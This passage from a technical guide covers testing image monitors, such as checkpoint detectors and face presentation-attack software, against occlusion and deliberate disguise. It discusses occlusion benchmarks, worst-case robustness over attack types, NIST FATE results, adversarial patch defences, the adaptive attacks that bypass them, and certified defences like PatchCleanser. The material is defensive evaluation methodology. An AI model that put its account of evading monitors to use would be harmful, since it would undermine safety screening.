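Gilroy and colleagues collected images of 820 pedestrians, from fully visible to 99% hidden, with at least 55 in each ten-point band. They ran seven detectors popular at the time. In general, detection began to drop significantly once more than half of the person was hidden, and it declined with occlusion whether or not the head was visible. Two detectors, SSD and SSDlite, found the most people at high levels of occlusion, but they also produced about 100 times as many false detections as the more selective Faster R-CNN. In one picture, SSD drew 84 boxes, and only one was correct. A curve of detection against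 visible fraction should therefore be reported with a false-alarm rate, just as a single detection rate should.

### Real and pasted-on occluders

Pasting an object over the target is easy and gives the exact fraction of the target that remains visible. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called IRUO to test whether results from such images predict performance with real obstructions. *Pattern Recognition* published the study in March 2026.

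The researchers started from videos in which each object was already labelled as unobstructed, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. They cropped out about 88,000 images of 23 kinds of object, such as parrots, zebras and fish. They then trained 14 combinations of model and training method on unobstructed images only and tested them at all three levels. The models had to name the object in each crop rather than find it in a larger scene, and their scores are the share of images they named correctly. For the artificial version of the test, the researchers covered unobstructed objects with plain boxes, patterned boxes, random noise or objects cut from other pictures.

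This table shows some of the results when more than half the object was hidden. Swin, DeiT and ViT are transformers, a newer type of neural network, while ResNeXt and VGG are convolutional networks.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Real occluder | Pasted object | Black box | Zebra-patterned box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 89% | 59% | 70% | 79% | 76% |
| DeiT | 86% | 57% | 73% | 75% | 36% |
| ResNeXt | 81% | 50% | 51% | 57% | 27% |
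| ViT | 80% | 48% | 35% | 26% | 16% |
| VGG | 76% | 43% | 48% | 52% | 40% |

With real occluders, each of the 14 combinations lost 29 to 35 points. The models that did best on unobstructed images also tended to do best on obstructed ones. CompositionalNet, a model designed especially for occlusion, came last at every level.

Artificial occluders mostly made the task look easier than it was with real ones. With up to half of the object hidden, Swin lost at most 4 points to any artificial occluder but 14 to real ones. But ViT did far worse with every kind of artificial occluder than with real ones, and several models that did well with a black box did badly with the zebra pattern. A tester who used only one artificial occluder could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model handles real occlusion.

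Kassaw and colleagues conclude that artificial occluders are good enough for ranking models, though not for predicting their accuracy. Their statistical test shows only that six rankings, five from artificial occluders and one from real ones, agree more than random orderings would. The test could give this result even if the five artificial rankings agreed with each other but differed from the real one. They did differ for ViT, which ranked eighth of 14 models with real occluders hiding up to half of the object and last with all five artificial kinds.

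The gap between real and pasted occluders may also come partly from differences in the pictures. The artificial test used photographs of unobstructed objects, while objects that are really hidden often appear in crowded scenes and may be small or blurred. The researchers removed small and blurred images from a subset of 552 that they showed to 20 people. On this subset, the best version of Swin lost 17 points between unobstructed objects and those more than half hidden, compared with 30 on the full test set. The subset also had equal numbers of each kind of object, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. People lost 15 points, from 95% to 80%, which suggests that much of the remaining loss is unavoidable.

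Detection can depend on the shape of an obstruction as well as how much of the object it hides. Swin nearly matched people when a solid box covered most of the object, but fell well behind when thin lines or a grid covered the same share, as a fence or foliage might. *Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Occluded Object Detection* (Wu, Moemeni and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of indoor objects that separately varies the amount of occlusion, its location and the kinds of object involved. A checkpoint evaluation could similarly test a knife under a laptop and a knife behind a tangle of cables as two conditions, even if the laptop and the cables each hide 60% of the knife.

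### Separating lost visibility from other causes

Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt describe how an object in front of a target can impair detection, both by hiding visible information and by adding distracting patterns. A test that only compares covered targets with uncovered ones can't separate the two effects, so the tester also needs controls in which only one of them is present.

Suppose a tester scans the same pistols in four arrangements, with these hypothetical results:

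| Arrangement | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Pistol alone | 90% |
| Laptop beside the pistol | 84% |
| Laptop covering 60% of the pistol | 50% |
| No laptop, but the image edge cuts off the same 60% | 58% |

Detection falls by 6 points when the laptop is in the picture without covering the pistol, and by another 34 when it covers part of the pistol. Cropping the image to remove the same part of the pistol, without adding anything, lowers detection by 32 points. This is only a rough estimate of the effect of missing information alone, because cropping also removes the pistol's surroundings, which may have helped the monitor. Targets cut off by the image edge should have their own category in the results, since the remedy is to move the camera or widen its view.

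Clutter can greatly reduce detection even when the target remains visible. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) describes simulated scenes with grocery items placed around a target. When the items formed a ring, the camera could still see the target in all but one scene. Yet the share of scenes in which the Grounding DINO detector reported the target fell from 100% to about 40% as the ring grew to 12 items. A tester who used the number of surrounding objects to measure occlusion would have wrongly attributed the entire drop to hidden targets.

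In a system with several stages, testers can also replace one stage's output with correct answers. The crowd-counting software first finds people, then links them across frames and applies rules to decide who has crossed the line. He and colleagues replaced the detector's boxes with the annotators' boxes in a tuned version of this software. In the lowest visibility band, recorded crossings rose from 99 to 173 out of 180. The linking and counting stages could therefore handle almost all of these crossings when given good boxes. Loosening the final checks would not have helped much. In another tracker, removing them recovered few of the missed crossings and cut precision from about 96% to 77%.

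### High confidence in the wrong object

Many operators send cases with mid-range scores to a person. This relies on partly hidden targets producing doubtful scores, which the July 2026 study of grocery items tested. This time the items stood between the camera and the target. The simulator counted the target's pixels that the camera could see, and the study classed the target as visible if there were at least 40.

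| Items in front of the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the target visible | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Average confidence score | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Scenes in which the detector reported the target | 95% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

Grounding DINO searches for any object a user names in text, such as a milk carton. Its confidence score hardly changed as the target was covered because the model had found a similar object nearby. With 12 items in the way, none of its high-confidence boxes fitted the target. The score therefore didn't indicate that the target was covered.

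Two other detectors, OWLv2 and SAM 3, gave lower scores on average as more of the target was covered, though the link was weak. OWLv2's scores distinguished covered targets from visible ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, compared with 0.50 (no better than guessing) for Grounding DINO. But at a threshold that detected 95% of the visible targets, OWLv2 still reported the target in 95% of the most obstructed scenes.

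The layout was unusually hard because the objects blocking the target were similar groceries. On real video, Grounding DINO's average score fell from 0.73 for fully visible objects to 0.53 for mostly hidden ones. It still reported the object in 99% of the 138 frames where little of it was visible, but 94% of those boxes counted as misses. Some of these misses may have been boxes drawn correctly around the whole object, including the hidden part, because a box had to match the visible part to count as correct.

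At a checkpoint, the danger is that a covered weapon's score never falls in the middle range. If a harmless lookalike lies beside the weapon, the score may be high, but the person checking the alarm sees a box around the lookalike and dismisses the alarm. If nothing similar is nearby, the score may be as low as for an empty bag. In the grocery scenes, a rule requiring another look whenever the score fell below the detector's threshold would have triggered in only 8% of the most obstructed scenes, although the target was hidden in 88% of them.

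A safer rule would refer cases to a person based on a separate measure of how much the sensor can see, such as the share of a bag too dense for X-rays to penetrate. Whatever the rule, testers should report how many covered targets it refers, since the detection rate and the average score don't show this.

### Looking from another angle

When a target is blocked from view, a system can try other viewpoints. In 40 of the grocery scenes, He compared a fixed camera with a procedure that searched other viewpoints and combined the best three. The target could be located in 5% of scenes with the fixed camera and 100% with the combined views, though the estimated position was within 10 cm of the truth in only 58%. The study did not measure the time or other resources the extra views required.

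Duke University's *Comparative Benchmarking of Single-View and Multi-View Models for Partially Obscured Object Detection* compared two detectors on city traffic scenes. Of the objects less than 40% visible, YOLO, which uses one image at a time, found 7.7%, while BEVFormer, which combines several cameras, found over 30%. The detectors also differ in design, so the extra cameras may explain only part of the gap. *FFBL-Coop* (2026) makes a narrower comparison, between properly combining information from cooperating cameras and simply pooling their boxes. Properly combining the information raised average precision, a score that rewards both finding targets and avoiding false detections, by 4.2 points for lightly covered cars and 5.1 points for more heavily covered ones.

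Even with several cameras, a monitoring system can miss a sizable share of heavily covered objects, and the extra views don't help when no camera can see the target.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, so an operator could use one as a monitor by asking whether a bag contains a knife. Researchers have tested how these models handle hidden objects, but not yet in a realistic screening job, and developers have since released newer models.

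In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked 22 models whether an object in a picture was partly hidden. Many scored close to 50%, which is what guessing would give. The best model scored 77%, compared with 97% for people. The models tended to answer that nothing was hidden. When they had to choose the correct description of the whole object, their average accuracy fell from 57% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden to 37% when at least two fifths was hidden.

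A detection rate alone can be especially misleading for such models. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes tests that blacked out part of a picture or replaced it with noise, then asked a model about an object. At the stronger masking level, blacking out cut LLaVA's detection rate from 92% to 61% with hardly any change in false alarms. With the same level of noise, Gemma 3 declined to give a definite answer to 78% of the questions and said yes to all the rest, so its detection rate rose to 100%, from 96% on clean pictures, but its false-alarm rate was also 100%.

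An answer such as "I can't tell" could help decide which cases to send to a person. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 models on pairs of videos of simulated moving objects. In some pairs, the videos were identical except that a wall hid the outcome in one of them. Without special instructions, the models usually gave a definite answer even when the outcome was hidden. Telling them to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient made a large difference. On the videos with a wall, one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro then declined to answer 89% of the time, up from 22%. Across the whole benchmark, it also declined more of the questions it could have answered, 4.9% compared with 1.5% before.

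The wording of the instruction is therefore part of the monitor, and a test result applies only to the wording used. The extra caution also leads to needless referrals, which at a rate of 4.9% would mean almost 500 more manual checks a day at a checkpoint that handles 10,000 objects daily.

### From the test mix to the field mix

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of targets that are mostly visible, 70% of those partly covered and 20% of those heavily covered. As with the three knife arrangements at the checkpoint, the overall detection rate is an average weighted by each band's share:

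| Visibility band | Detection rate | Share in the test | Share in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly visible | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Partly covered | 70% | 15% | 30% |
| Heavily covered | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| **Overall detection rate** | | **87.5%** | **65%** |

Both columns are for the same monitor. A buyer who saw only the 87.5% detection rate would expect it to miss one target in eight, but it would miss more than one in three in the field.

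Leaving heavily covered targets out of the test makes the forecast even worse, because the test result rises to (0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 70%) / 0.95, or 91%. Benchmarks often leave out such targets. The heavy category ends at 75% hidden in CityPersons and at 80% in Caltech Pedestrian, and Liu and colleagues removed pictures in which the target was too well hidden to recognise. Such exclusions are reasonable for comparing models on answerable questions, but failing to detect a smuggled knife is still a miss, even if nobody could have recognised it. In the crowd videos at the start of this section, removing the people who were less than 25% visible would raise ByteTrack's detection rate from 80% to 91% (497 of 544).

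Reweighting assumes that the detection rate within each visibility band stays the same in the field, which is only roughly true. On two further crowd videos, ByteTrack detected 95% of people who were at least 75% visible and 33% of those less than 25% visible, compared with 98% and 46% in the earlier results. A band that wide can include mostly people who are 20% visible in one place and mostly people who are 5% visible in another. Narrower bands or a fitted detection curve reduce this problem but need more test targets.

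The tester also needs to know what share of targets in the field falls into each visibility band. The monitor's alarms give a biased estimate because they leave out the targets it missed. In the example, 58% of the targets it catches in the field are mostly visible, 32% are partly covered and only 9% are heavily covered. A tester who used these shares would calculate a detection rate of 80% instead of 65%. Dividing the number of catches in each band by that band's detection rate corrects the error, as long as the rates are right and none is close to zero. Directly sampling how people pack bags or walk past the camera is more reliable.

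A test with few heavily covered targets also gives an imprecise forecast. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance errors, is the square root of

Σ *w*² × *D* × (1 − *D*) / *n*, summed over the bands

where *w* is the band's share in the field, *D* its detection rate and *n* its number of independent test targets. With 400 targets in the test mix, only 20 are heavily covered, and the standard error of the 65% is 3.3 points. About two thirds of the variance comes from those 20 targets. Splitting the same 400 targets equally among the three bands would cut the standard error to 1.8 points.

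## Testing against deliberate disguise

Reweighting doesn't work for disguised inputs, because the opponent decides how often each condition occurs. The smuggler in the earlier example placed all ten knives along the metal frame, where the monitor caught none.

Testers therefore sort disguises into attack types, which are classes of disguise that they test and report separately. Robustness is the lowest detection rate over a stated set of types:

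robustness = minimum of *D*(*a*) over all attack types *a* in the set

where *D*(*a*) is the detection rate for type *a*.

Suppose a tester tries ten attack types, 100 times each. The monitor catches nine of them 99% of the time and the tenth 30% of the time. The average detection rate is (9 × 99% + 30%) / 10, or about 92%, which is a fair estimate for an opponent who picks a type at random. An opponent who knows the weakness can use only the tenth type and get through 70% of the time, almost nine times as often as the random opponent.

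The result depends on which disguises are tested as well as on the monitor. Adding an eleventh type that the monitor catches 95% of the time would leave the minimum at 30%, and adding one that it catches 10% of the time would lower it to 10%. No addition can raise the minimum, so a test gives only an upper limit on how well the monitor would do against an opponent who can use any disguise. More trials of the same types don't change this. With 30 hits in 100, the 95% upper bound for the tenth type is 38%, so an informed opponent very probably faces a detection rate below that. The matching lower bound of 22% applies only to the tenth type, because an untested disguise might get through every time.

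Luck also affects the minimum. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of every type, but the tester tries each of the ten types only 20 times. Any one type has a 7.5% chance of getting 17 hits or fewer, so there is a 54% chance that at least one of the ten will, and the tester will report a robustness of 85% or less instead of the true 95%. Fresh trials of the lowest-scoring type would correct this.

### How face-recognition testers rate attacks

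Someone may hold another person's photograph up to a camera to get into that person's bank account, or wear a mask to evade a watchlist search. The industry calls this a presentation attack and sells software that checks each image for signs of one. Such software is a monitor whose targets are the attacks and whose harmless inputs are images of honest users.

The international standard for testing it is ISO/IEC 30107-3, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It uses two error rates with unwieldy names:

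- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software accepts as genuine. Testers calculate it for each attack type, and it equals 100% minus the detection rate for that type.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of honest users whom the software flags as attackers, in other words the false-alarm rate.

The standard treats each attack type separately because a representative sample of attacks may not exist. ISO/IEC estimate that known materials and their variations give tens of thousands of attack types for fingerprint readers alone. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of trials, and its error rates still wouldn't apply to new materials.

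An example in the standard compares two systems on ten attack types. The first detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second detects 85% of each type. The first is worse for security despite its higher average, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type can defeat it every time. It would be the better choice only if something else kept attackers from using that type.

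Robustness is 100% minus the highest APCER for any type of fake. Fakes of the same type also vary in quality, so the standard suggests assuming that the attacker always presents the best possible one. This gives a guaranteed minimum detection rate, but only for the fakes in the test. Evaluators then rate the effort and expertise that the successful fakes required, so that an operator can distinguish an attack anyone could manage from one that needs a specialist.

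### NIST's evaluation of 82 programs

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used these error rates to compare 82 programs submitted by 45 developers in January and February 2023. NIST ran the programs on about 20,000 images of nine types of attack and 21,000 images of honest users. All 82 programs checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion, where people try to avoid being recognized.

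The programs worked only on stored images, without special sensors or interaction with the person. If a program failed to process an image, NIST counted the image as flagged. A program could therefore improve its detection rate by rejecting difficult images, but any images of honest users it rejected would count as false alarms.

The table shows how often programs detected each type of evasion, with each program's threshold set to flag 1% of honest users. The "best program" column shows the highest rate any program achieved for each type. The other columns show the rates of two programs, from the companies Kakao Brain and Aware, for every type.

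| Attack type | Best program | kakao-001 | aware-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 87% | 87% | 49% |
| Type 2 (undisclosed) | 88% | 88% | 67% |
| Silicone mask | 95% | 43% | 90% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 38% | 18% | 24% |
| Type 5 (undisclosed) | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Protective face mask | 100% | 99% | 49% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 86% | 86% | 20% |
| Photo or screen | 99% | 98% | 92% |
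| Photo or screen, cropped | 94% | 88% | 69% |
| Type 9 (undisclosed) | 95% | 89% | 66% |
| **Average** | **88%** | **80%** | **56%** |
| **Lowest** | **38%** | **18%** | **20%** |

On average, kakao-001 is far better than aware-002. Against an evader who knows each program's weakness, the two are about equal, at 18% and 20%, because the first figure is uncertain by about 3 points. The "best program" column combines results from several products, so it doesn't describe any one product an operator could buy, but an operator could run several programs together. When Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four of the more accurate programs, the combination beat the best single program on every impersonation type and most evasion types.

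Type 4 attacks were hard for every program to catch. At a 99% catch rate, even the best program would have flagged 19% of honest users.

The two photo rows come from the same 1,417 images, but the cropped version leaves out the edge of the photograph or tablet and the person's hands. Detection by aware-002 fell from 92% to 69% with cropping, so it may have relied partly on those surroundings. Testers can easily define an attack type too broadly. Here, a single rate for "photo or screen" would have hidden the difference between the two versions.

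NIST originally planned to name none of the attack types, to encourage defences that work broadly and discourage developers from tuning their programs to the test. It later named those that several developers detected well. All nine types are publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them. Because type 4 is still unnamed, operators can't judge whether it can be prepared in an hour or needs a professional workshop, or whether they need to worry about it.

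These rates describe software from early 2023 and may not hold for current products. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing test with results updated in January 2026, covers the separate problem of photographs that blend the faces of different people. Some newer collections include many more types of attack. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) describes a contest with 54 types, 14 physical and 40 digital.

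### Eleven defences against adversarial patches

NIST's test used a fixed collection of images, so no attacker could adjust a fake after studying a program. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Researchers have studied such attacks mostly with adversarial patches, which are patterns computed to make an object detector overlook whatever carries them. Many defences try to find the patch and remove it before the detector processes the image.

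*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. The attacks produced 94 kinds of patch, which the researchers inserted digitally into photographs to make 94,000 images. The attacker knew the detector fully but, in the main test, ignored the defence.

The table shows how well the detectors found people carrying patches, measured by average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. Without any defence, the detectors averaged 31.

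| Defence | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The average scores of the top three defences are less than a point apart, but their lowest scores differ by up to 15 points. PAD also needs about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. The remaining two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, have proofs that no attack of a given kind can succeed. In a separate test with one attack method and two detectors, they scored about 70, compared with about 87 for NutNet.

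Zheng and colleagues found that a defence's accuracy in locating patches is a poor guide to how well it protects detectors, although some developers judge defences this way. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet gave the best protection with only average accuracy. With one attack method, the area NAPGuard marked had an overlap of 49% with the real patch and PAD's had 21%, yet the detectors scored 68 with NAPGuard and 73 with PAD. Larger patches were easier to locate, but the detectors did worse on them.

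The researchers recommend using average precision for the attacked object, here the person, because it closely matched the share of attacks that failed. This is unsurprising because both measure whether the detector still finds the person. Their finding that accuracy in locating patches can mislead a buyer is more useful.

The improvement a defence brings can also mislead, so an operator should care more about the final score. Undefended detectors scored 73 and 71 against natural-looking patches made by two attack methods, compared with 34 to 44 against three other methods. SAC changed the scores for the natural-looking patches by less than 0.2 points. Zheng and colleagues count this as a failure of the defence, although these patches did much less harm in the first place.

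A further test shows how far an untried attack can lower a defence's minimum score. SAC scored between 52 and 70 against five attack methods, but 34 and 4 against two others. Adding those two methods also lowered Adyolo's minimum from 63 to 8 and NAPGuard's from 69 to 50. The researchers then retrained the three defences on their new dataset, which did not include the two extra methods. Against those methods, SAC's scores rose to 64 and 71 and NAPGuard's to 71 and 73, but Adyolo's reached only 38 and 22.

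Finally, Zheng and colleagues redesigned the attacks with full knowledge of each defence. They conclude that such adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. SAC and LGS were easy to bypass, while PAD was largely unaffected. DIFFender had the lowest average in the ordinary test and NutNet the highest, but DIFFender was less susceptible to the adaptive attacks. Zmask and Jedi resisted the attacks relatively well because they respond to properties that make patches effective, so suppressing those properties also weakens the attack.

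### When a failed attack looks like robustness

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its complexity and DIFFender's to its randomness. Attack software usually calculates which small change to a pattern would help most, makes that change, and repeats the process thousands of times. Complexity and randomness make that calculation difficult. When an attack fails, the defence may be strong, or a different search method may still succeed.

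In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) describe a case of the latter. They attacked two models that mark vehicles in aerial images, using identical settings. The attack succeeded in 12.5% of cases against one model and 0.5% against the other, Swin-T. An ordinary decal of the same size did about as well against Swin-T (0.3%). According to the search log, the pattern had been getting worse as the search went on, so the low success rate was not good evidence that Swin-T's design made it immune. After the researchers repaired the method, it succeeded against Swin-T in 5.9% of cases.

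Swin-T was still harder to attack than the other model, though the researchers compared only one run of each. A tester who reports that an adaptive attack failed should therefore show that the search made progress and try at least one other method.

### Digital, simulated and printed tests

Most published patch tests are digital, meaning the tester pastes a pattern into an existing photograph. A real pattern has to still work after it is printed, in changing light, and from different distances and angles. Tests with printed patterns include these conditions but are slow, so they tend to be small. Simulations fall between the two in realism and speed.

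In 2023, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, measured how much a simple digital test exaggerates. They took 14,651 traffic signs in real street photographs and estimated the angle and lighting of each one, so that software could draw any pattern on the sign as it would appear in that scene. For comparison, they also ran the usual kind of test, with a standard picture of a sign on a random background. An attack succeeded if the detector recognised the sign without the pattern but missed or misread it with the pattern. These are the success rates for the smallest of three pattern sizes:

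| Detector | Simple digital test | Realistic rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73% | 39% |
| YOLOF | 89% | 39% |
| DINO | 57% | 28% |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on attacks | 44% | 5% |
| YOLOF, trained on attacks | 73% | 13% |
| DINO, trained on attacks | 23% | 0.1% |

Lighting explained much of the gap. When the researchers left it out of the rendering, attack success rates rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. The simple test also didn't predict which signs were easiest to attack, so a tester couldn't correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount. For the three ordinary detectors, the gap was smaller with the largest patterns, which succeeded against the ordinary Faster R-CNN 82% of the time even with realistic rendering. But for two of the three detectors trained on attacks, Faster R-CNN and DINO, the gap was wider with the largest patterns than with the smallest.

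The low attack success rates against detectors trained on attacks warrant some caution. The attacker had to use one pattern for all signs of a class. When Hingun and colleagues allowed a separate pattern for each sign, success against the trained Faster R-CNN rose from 5% to 16%. They tried several further attacks and found no sign that the search for effective patterns had failed, but they still call their conclusion tentative. They also checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs. That check compared the pattern's position and colours, but did not test whether a detector reacts to a rendered pattern as it does to a printed one.

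In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested 23 published attacks on 48 detectors entirely in a driving simulator, which let them repeat exactly the same weather, distances and camera angles for every attack. Some attacks on vehicles reduced the detection rate by more than 70%, while others reduced it by less than 20%. Most attacks on the detection of people also reduced the rate by less than 20%.

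The attacks were generally weaker than in the papers that introduced them. Lian and colleagues suggest that this is because newer detectors are more robust and their own test covers more difficult conditions. Another likely reason is that they used ready-made patterns, most of which other researchers had designed for other detectors. The results therefore indicate how well old attacks work against new detectors, and an attacker who adapted a pattern to a new detector might do considerably better.

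A simulator's average over weather and angles may seem to conflict with a worst-case measure. But an opponent chooses only some of the conditions. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, one pattern succeeded in 69% of cases when the aircraft was 19–30 metres up and 3.6% at 50–63 metres. A driver can choose the pattern but not the height of somebody else's drone. The tester should take the minimum over what the opponent controls and the average over the rest:

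robustness = minimum over *a* of Σ *w* × *D*(*a*, *c*), summed over the conditions *c*

where *w* is the share of the time that condition *c* occurs in the field. If the opponent can wait for fog or darkness, the weather belongs with the attack type instead.

### Results with printed patterns

Printing attack patterns can change which one is the most dangerous. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested patterns on a vehicle's roof and on the ground around it. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. The table shows how much the patterns reduced the detector's score for the vehicle, first in digital images and then, once printed, in video of a side street filmed from about 40 metres up.

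| Position of the pattern | Digital reduction | Printed reduction |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 66–80% |
| Around the vehicle | 86% | 25–57% |

The digital and printed figures use slightly different formulas, but the order clearly reverses. A tester who printed only the strongest digital attack would have chosen the ground pattern and made the detector look more robust than it was. Printing several of the strongest digital attacks is safer.

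An object's score can also drop without the monitor missing it. If a vehicle's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, a monitor with a threshold of 0.25 still flags it. An operator would therefore need to know the detection rate at the threshold in use.

Any object on a roof can confuse a detector, so a test needs a control pattern of the same size. In the digital images, average precision was 56 without a pattern, 20 with a random pattern on the roof and 6 with the optimised one. The random pattern therefore accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimised patterns. The random pattern reduced their detector scores by only 29%, which supports their explanation, but the average precision results do not support it. Shrestha and colleagues found a similar problem with four other detectors. Their patterns succeeded in 3% to 7% of cases, and between half and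 nine tenths of that success came simply from having an object there.

Subtracting the control result is right for a researcher who wants to know how much the optimised pattern contributes. But an operator needs the figure before subtraction, because a target that goes undetected under a plain grey square is still a miss.

Tests of printed disguises are often too small to be conclusive. Shrestha and colleagues found no evidence that their printed decals worked, but the upper bound on the success rate was 13.3%, the same as for zero successes in 21 independent trials. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%, which is below that bound, so the printed test neither confirmed nor contradicted the prediction.

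Other researchers report better results for the attacker. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches kept high success rates after they were printed and used in real scenes. Such reports are hard to compare because many physical tests present isolated successes without an objective measure, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out. One possible compromise, used in *AdvScene* (2026), is to reconstruct a real scene on a computer and view the same fixed pattern from many controlled positions.

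Defences can also perform differently against printed patches than in digital tests. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of printed patch at different distances, angles and light levels. Most defences that had done well in digital tests also did well on these photographs, but PAD fell behind many of the others because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the picture.

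### What a test report should state

A robustness figure means little without a description of the attacker. Shrestha and colleagues tested two attacks on the same model using 24 aerial images. A single printable pattern designed to work on every vehicle succeeded in 42% of cases, while a new pattern fitted to each image succeeded in all 24. The researchers call the second result an upper bound rather than a real attack, since nobody can know the exact image in advance. A report that didn't specify the attack could give the detection rate as either 58% or 0%.

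For the checkpoint with ten attack types, a report might contain these hypothetical entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Testers knew the model's design and the defence, but not the threshold |
| Access | A copy of the monitor that showed its scores |
| Effort | Two specialists for four weeks, with 200 practice scans |
| Attack types | Ten, including those that failed, with 100 final trials each |
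| Control | Undisguised targets, and targets with a plain covering of the same size |
| Lowest detection rate | 30%, repeated with fresh trials |
| False-alarm rate | 1% of harmless bags, at the same threshold |

Access matters because an attacker who can see scores learns much more from each attempt than one who sees only whether an alarm sounds. Testers should keep the practice scans separate from the final trials. Otherwise the results would include the lucky attempts that led them to choose a disguise.

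The false-alarm rate must come from the same threshold as the detection rate, because a small change in threshold can greatly change the result. In NIST's evaluation, the program cyberlink-002 detected 59% of type 9 evasion attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest users, and 99% at a threshold that flagged 2.7%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99% detection rate and the 1% false-alarm rate, although the program never achieved both at once. The tester should also measure false alarms with any defence switched on, since the defence can introduce errors. For example, training on attacks lowered the average precision of the detectors in *REAP* by about 5 points on ordinary images.

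Even with all these details, another laboratory may get a different result. ISO/IEC warn that error rates depend on the tester's skill and resources, so a more experienced tester may succeed more often with the same type of fake. The report should therefore identify the testers and disclose any stake they had in the result. Testers hired by the vendor have less reason to keep trying new disguises after the first few fail. Laboratory tests also leave out the staff who respond to alarms, but undercover tests can include them.

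## Guarantees against limited alterations

Attack tests give only an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound can come from a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that, for one input, no alteration within a stated limit changes the monitor's output. The limit might be one square sticker that covers 2% of the image, in any position and with any pattern.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system answers correctly and that carry such a certificate. If a system classifies 84 of 100 images correctly and 62 of those have certificates, its certified accuracy is 62%. This is a lower bound on its accuracy under attack (*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, 2023). The other 22 correct answers may or may not be vulnerable.

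A checkpoint operator should calculate certified accuracy for targets alone. This gives the certified detection rate, the share of targets that the monitor is guaranteed to flag. Most bags are harmless, so certified accuracy over all bags would mainly measure how hard it is to make a harmless bag trigger an alarm, which smugglers don't want to do. As with any detection rate, the operator should also report the false-alarm rate.

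### Masking every possible position

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced a widely used certificate against stickers. The method masks part of the image, runs an ordinary classifier on the rest, and repeats this with the mask in other places. A sticker can't affect the classifier's answer when the mask covers it completely.

The masks must be large enough that one of them covers the whole sticker wherever it is. If the sticker is *p* pixels wide and neighbouring masks start *s* pixels apart, each mask must be at least *p* + *s* − 1 pixels wide. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used images 32 pixels wide, stickers 5 pixels wide and masks that start 5 pixels apart, so each mask had to be 9 pixels wide. One mask covers pixels 0 to 8 and the next covers 5 to 13. A sticker that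 starts at pixel 4 ends at pixel 8, inside the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 5 is inside the next. There are six mask positions across and six down, which makes 36 masks.

A simple majority vote among the 36 answers would be unsafe. Perhaps only one mask covers the sticker, and the attacker can influence the other 35 answers. PatchCleanser therefore follows three steps:

1. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
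2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all these two-mask answers match the original minority answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes, return the majority answer.

An unaltered test image *x* with the correct label *y* receives a certificate if

*f*(*x* with masks *i* and *j*) = *y* for every pair of masks *i* and *j*

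where *f* is the classifier and a pair may use the same mask twice. With 36 masks there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs to check. The tester never has to build an attack.

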